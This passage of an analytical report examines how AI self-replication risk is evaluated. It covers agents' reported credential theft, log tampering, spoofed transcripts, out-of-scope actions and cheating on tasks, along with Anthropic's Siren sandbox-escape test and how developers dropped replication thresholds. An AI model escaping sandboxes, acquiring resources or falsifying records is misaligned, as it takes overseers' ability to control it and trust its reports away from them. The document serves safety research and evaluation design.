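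Both views are plausible, and they lead to different expectations about replication. On Mitchell's view, the main danger is a person telling a capable agent to spread. Hobbhahn is also concerned that an agent with an innocent task could copy itself because extra copies would help. The incidents give some support to this second possibility, since the agents took computers, credentials and accounts when these were useful. But the reports of these incidents don't describe any agent trying to keep itself running for its own sake.

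### Realism against containment

A fully realistic replication test would need real banks, hosting companies, customers and investigators, most of them unaware that it was a test. Evaluators can't simply arrange this, because entering a computer without its owner's permission is a crime in most countries, as is using a forged document to open a bank account. An evaluator who told an agent to do either could expect to be held responsible.

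Consent solves part of the problem. The student whose login details the agents tried to steal in 2023 had agreed to take part, and the customers of Andon Labs' shops were making ordinary purchases of real goods. A hosting company could also agree to let an agent try to open an account. But a company that knows about the test may watch more closely than usual, and its consent wouldn't cover its other customers or any strangers the agent contacted.

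Even a small chance of misbehaviour matters when evaluators run many tests. If AISI's rate of 10 in 122 runs held under the same conditions, an agent would take unsanctioned action against somebody outside the test in about 82 of every 1,000 runs. Evaluators could accept that rate in a sealed simulation, but not on the open internet.

Evaluations that are only partly realistic can create dangers. Some of OpenAI's tasks were impossible as written because they referred to files on the internet that agents couldn't reach, and agents started looking for ways around the block. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the puzzle without exceeding its scope. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, although some of its agents broke them even when they had everything they needed. Anthropic's case also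 shows that an agent that has been told it is in a simulation may treat a real company as part of the exercise.

The organisations first responded by stopping tests. Anthropic paused all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and promised to check every possible route to the internet before running any again. AISI ended the related runs and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, cut off outgoing traffic from the research environment, and by 25 July had stopped all training and use of the research model that was mainly responsible. It did not let lower-risk cyber tests resume automatically.

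These precautions were sensible, but they make it harder to improve the evidence about replication, because evaluators now have the most reason to restrict the tests that most closely resemble the real world.

### Designs for safer tests

AISI plans to keep some internet access while controlling it more tightly. It is adding controls to its simulated networks so that it can allow some connections and block others. Evaluators will have to justify giving agents internet access, which used to be the default in these tests. New monitoring during tests will be able to block out-of-scope actions. AISI is also adding checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

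Such monitoring needs records that the agents can't alter. Greenblatt says that agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. An evaluator who trusted the agents' transcripts could have misjudged what the agents had achieved and when to intervene.

Anthropic has tested agents in a sandbox they can leave without reaching the real world. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which Claude gets a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something useful just outside. An agent that gets out enters a second, sealed sandbox (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue*, 2026). The weaknesses are easy to find because the test is meant to show whether the model will use them.

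Six models went through more than 1,700 scenarios. The four most recent looked or tried to reach outside in 21% to 32% of them. The figure for Mythos 5, the model behind most of AISI's incident, was 25.8%. The four models misused what they found, in ways no reasonable reading of the task would allow, in only 0.6% to 1.6%, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*.

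When Anthropic's instructions described the sandbox and added six rules, models reached outside it 68% to 96% less often. With those instructions, the recent models reached outside in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 still did in nearly a quarter. AISI had not specifically instructed its agents to avoid social engineering or to limit how they used the internet, so better instructions might have prevented some of what they did, though probably not all of it.

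Evaluators could adapt Siren's design to test replication. They might put a mock hosting company and a funded account in the outer sandbox, then see whether an agent given an ordinary maintenance task used them to start a copy of itself. This would put nobody outside at risk. But the recent models raised the possibility that they were being tested in 43% to 67% of Siren's scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. Anthropic's researchers don't know whether the recent models behaved better because of their training or because they suspected a test, and an adapted version would have the same problem.

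Evaluators can also learn more from incidents that have already happened. METR has called for independent investigations into their causes, as The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would examine the agents' reasoning, the safeguards in place and the training that may have encouraged the behaviour. They would also ask whether an agent would have been willing to do something more serious in different circumstances. To study self-proliferation, they could recreate, in a sealed environment, the point at which an agent controlled somebody else's servers, put model weights within its reach, and see whether it copied them.

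## How developers and evaluators use the results

In 2023, if a model scored high enough on a short set of replication tasks, Anthropic would have had to strengthen its security before training the model further. By mid-2026, replication scores alone no longer triggered such a requirement at Anthropic or OpenAI. METR had largely stopped testing replication directly and was inferring the risk from the length of the software tasks its agents could complete.

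### A trigger becomes a checkpoint

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs) by what they could do and set safeguards for each level. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of replication "in the lab". Anthropic would then have to make it unlikely that criminals and other non-state attackers could steal the model's weights. If Anthropic was not ready to do this, it would pause training.

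The policy gave five example tasks, each meant to take an expert two to eight hours. They included adding a feature to a web framework, fine-tuning an open model, and building a simple worm for machines with almost no defences. An agent passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and a model reached the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. Anthropic deliberately made this rule lenient to get an early warning. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeded 10% of the time at every task would have a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five, and one that succeeded 5% of the time would have a 32% chance.

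Anthropic supplied a funded Amazon account for tasks that needed cloud servers, explaining that it was "not trying to test ability to overcome anti-bot measures". A model could therefore reach the threshold without being able to open an account or earn money, and Anthropic acknowledged that an ASL-3 model would probably not persist in the real world. It suggested that real-world replication might belong at the next level, ASL-4, where a model could gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it.

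In October 2024, version 2.0 of the policy turned the trigger into a checkpoint. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought abilities at this level required ASL-3 safeguards. A later version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), defines the checkpoint as the ability to do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks without help. Once a model reached it, Anthropic would aim to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so, publish an update, and start testing for automated AI research and any additional risks.

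*Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic did not explain the change. Anthropic did give a reason, but it was a conclusion about the threat without the supporting analysis. That conclusion is consistent with Anthropic's 2023 statement that such models were unlikely to persist, but it does not explain why Anthropic never set a separate threshold for real-world replication, the suggested ASL-4 ability. The 2025 version mentions systems that earn revenue and run copies of themselves in hard-to-stop operations, but only as an example of what might lie beyond the checkpoint. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* identifies a related gap. The 2023 policy's "containment" measures were supposed to address both a model's escape and theft by people, while the later version covers only security.

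### Frameworks without a replication threshold

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the new version has no replication checkpoint. The July update, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one automated research, and one misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. The last comes closest to replication, but it covers sabotage by systems that an organisation relies on heavily and trusts with sensitive assets, so an agent that pays for its own rented server would not meet it. The thresholds also bind Anthropic less than in 2023, because it now presents the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following them alone.

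Anthropic (2026) gave several general reasons for the rewrite, but none specific to replication. One was that fixed thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results aren't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Replication tests have the same problem now that models pass many of the component tasks. This ambiguity is a good reason to look at more kinds of evidence, but it doesn't make the risk less important.

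The change probably made little immediate difference to Anthropic's safeguards. The company had activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because of the risk from chemical and biological weapons, so a model that later passed the 2023 replication tasks would have triggered measures that were mostly in place already. The policy now states no point at which greater replication ability would require further safeguards.

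OpenAI made a similar change in spring 2025. Replication had been in a tracked category, but *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists autonomous replication and adaptation as a research category. The *Preparedness Framework* defines research categories as abilities that could pose risks of severe harm but don't yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a tracked risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* concludes that replication no longer determines whether OpenAI can release a model.

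The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, strongly disliked this change. He argued that replication was clearly mature enough to track, since AISI had published RepliBench that same week and the results showed models getting close. RepliBench weakens any claim that replication ability can't be measured, but it tests the steps separately and mostly without opposition, so it doesn't establish how much harm a model could do by replicating. OpenAI could reasonably have doubted that the link to severe harm was well understood and still kept tracking the category as a precaution.

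Cybersecurity is still a tracked category in OpenAI's framework, so the framework may flag a model that would replicate by breaking into other people's machines. It is less likely to flag one that would rent servers with legitimately earned money or through an account in somebody else's name.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, included a threshold very close to autonomous replication and adaptation. A model would reach it by acquiring resources on its own and using them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 version dropped that threshold but kept others on automating AI research. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess the risk of losing control of a model. It lists self-replication among the relevant capabilities but lets each company decide what level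 of risk is acceptable.

These developers removed replication while scores were rising quickly, and none did so because tests had shown that models were incapable of it. Concentrating on abilities that cause harm directly is defensible, since a copy that can't do anything dangerous is mainly a nuisance. But Kinniment and colleagues cared about replication because it makes a model's other risks much harder to assess, and thresholds for weapons or research don't address that concern.

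### METR's argument from task length

METR's priorities had also changed by 2025. Its progress report for that summer describes tracking whether AI tools are speeding up AI research as a top priority, and presents a public dashboard of time horizons. METR still assessed rogue replication, its term for AI systems being able to acquire and maintain the resources they need and evade shutdown, but only indirectly, from performance on software tasks.

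Time horizons have grown fairly steadily for years, so METR could use them to estimate how capable a developer's models might be in six months. A suite in which nearly every run fails shows no such trend. The estimate matters because a model could cause trouble inside a company before its release. The disadvantage of time horizons is that the tasks used to measure them contain no banks, customers or investigators.

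The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation shows how the argument worked. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The estimate was in line with the trend, since GPT-5's had been 2 hours 17 minutes.

METR then projected the horizon forward under pessimistic assumptions. It resampled its data many times and used each sample to estimate a growth rate for OpenAI's models and this model's horizon. It also assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier. At the 97.5th percentile of these projections, the horizon reached 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed most other ways of projecting the trend would give an upper bound below 20 hours.

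METR then compared that level of ability with what replication would require. A model with a horizon under 20 hours would fail more than half the time at longer tasks, such as setting up a system for running language models that keeps working when hardware fails, which a replicating agent might well need. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. It also allowed for the gap between benchmarks and the real world, and for the extra reliability needed against fraud teams and the police. It concluded that OpenAI's models were very unlikely to replicate over the next six months unless progress broke sharply from the trend.

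METR's own research supported the claim that benchmarks overstate what agents can do. In a randomised trial, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools, although they thought the tools had made them faster. When METR gave an agent a few of the same tasks, the agent's code often passed the automated tests but very rarely passed human review.

The conclusion was well supported for November 2025, because the gap between a horizon of less than three hours and one of more than 20 was wide. But METR did not specify how long a horizon replication would need. It judged that 20 hours was still too short, and did not base this on a study of replication. The argument also relied partly on confidential information from OpenAI about the assumptions behind the 20-hour bound, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published report.

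### How the projection held up

By spring 2026, the gap had mostly closed. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it estimated 11.3 hours when it scored cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it scored cheating as success.

These figures do not show that the projection was wrong. It concerned OpenAI's models, whereas Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are Anthropic's. METR had also changed its method. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. If the new method raised longer horizons in the same proportion, the projected worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes would become roughly 17 to 21 hours. Opus 4.6 would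 be comfortably below that, as would GPT-5.6 Sol under the stricter scoring. Mythos Preview could be on either side.

A more serious problem is that METR's tasks could no longer be used to tell whether a leading model's time horizon was below 20 hours. This limit was already visible in November 2025, when METR estimated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. The estimate was only about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the tasks that seemed faulty. A real model near the projected worst case would have been close to the top of what the tasks could measure. The newer suite has a similar ceiling, since METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. A model reported at "at least 16 hours" could therefore have a true horizon of 17 hours or 40.

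The estimate also now depends far more on how cheating is scored. Counting it as success raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by 42%, but it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's by a factor of at least 24. The table shows what different horizons could imply under Ord's original assumption that the chance of failure is constant per unit of task length. It is only an illustration because, as discussed earlier, that assumption is disputed.

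| 50% time horizon | Model | Success on a 20-hour task | On a 40-hour task | On a 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 hours | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.6% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 11.3 hours | GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating as failure | 29% | 9% | 0.005% |
| 16 hours | Claude Mythos Preview, minimum | 42% | 18% | 0.1% |
| 270 hours | GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating as success | 95% | 90% | 66% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's chance of completing a job that would take a skilled person four weeks is about two in three if cheating counts as success, and 1 in 18,000 if it doesn't. The stricter score better measures whether a model can do software work as intended. For replication, the better score depends on whether the cheating would also work outside the test.

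No one knows which column applies to replication, either. Agents took an hour or less to copy a mid-sized model onto a prepared machine, while supporting a population of copies is ongoing work. An agent in the real world can also retry after many failures, which a single long task doesn't allow for.

### What the inability argument now rests on

METR's argument relied on both the model's limited ability and the extra difficulty of the real world. As models become more capable, the argument depends more on that extra difficulty.

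Suppose replication is about as hard as a 20-hour software task, and an evaluator wants to argue that a model has less than a 1% chance of replicating on a given attempt. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a 0.6% chance of completing a task of that length, so the argument holds even if the real world adds no difficulty. Mythos Preview has a 42% chance, so real-world obstacles would have to stop about 98% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. The numbers are only illustrative, but as models improve, this kind of argument can come to depend almost entirely on banks, hosting companies and the police stopping replication attempts.

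Evaluators have some evidence of how much worse agents do in the real world than on benchmarks, and the gap varies greatly by ability. Andon Labs' shops showed that agents are still much worse at earning money than their coding scores would suggest, but their hacking ability carried over to Hugging Face's live systems with little apparent loss. Assuming that agents generally do worse outside benchmarks therefore understates the risk from an agent that steals computing power, even if it is about right for one that has to run a business. Some of METR's evidence for that assumption is also dated, since the developers in its randomised trial used tools from early 2025.

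There is much less evidence about the defenders. Nobody has measured how reliable an agent must be to keep its accounts and servers for months while fraud teams and the police look for it. Existing figures either cover single obstacles, such as the share of fake documents an identity check accepts, or are based on human criminals. METR's expectation is also more convincing for a large population of agents that funds itself through fraud than for a few copies of a small model on a server a person pays for.

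METR's conclusion covered only the six months after November 2025, and that period has ended. Its later Frontier Risk Report is less reassuring, but it covers rogue deployments inside AI companies and doesn't directly address whether today's models could support themselves outside those companies.

Anthropic has begun to rely less on what models can't do when it assesses risks in areas close to self-proliferation. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher. It said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like, so it also published a report on the risk of sabotage. For misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, Anthropic expects early safety arguments to depend heavily on models' inability to cause harm. It expects later arguments to add restrictions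 on the models, monitoring, and evidence that they have no tendency to deceive or sabotage.

A developer that runs a model itself can guard against replication by limiting outgoing data, watching what agents do with cloud accounts and shutting agents down. It loses those options once it publishes the weights. The safety argument for an open-weight model has to rest on the model's inability to replicate or on defenders whom the developer doesn't control. A developer that relies on such defenders should measure how well they work before releasing the weights.
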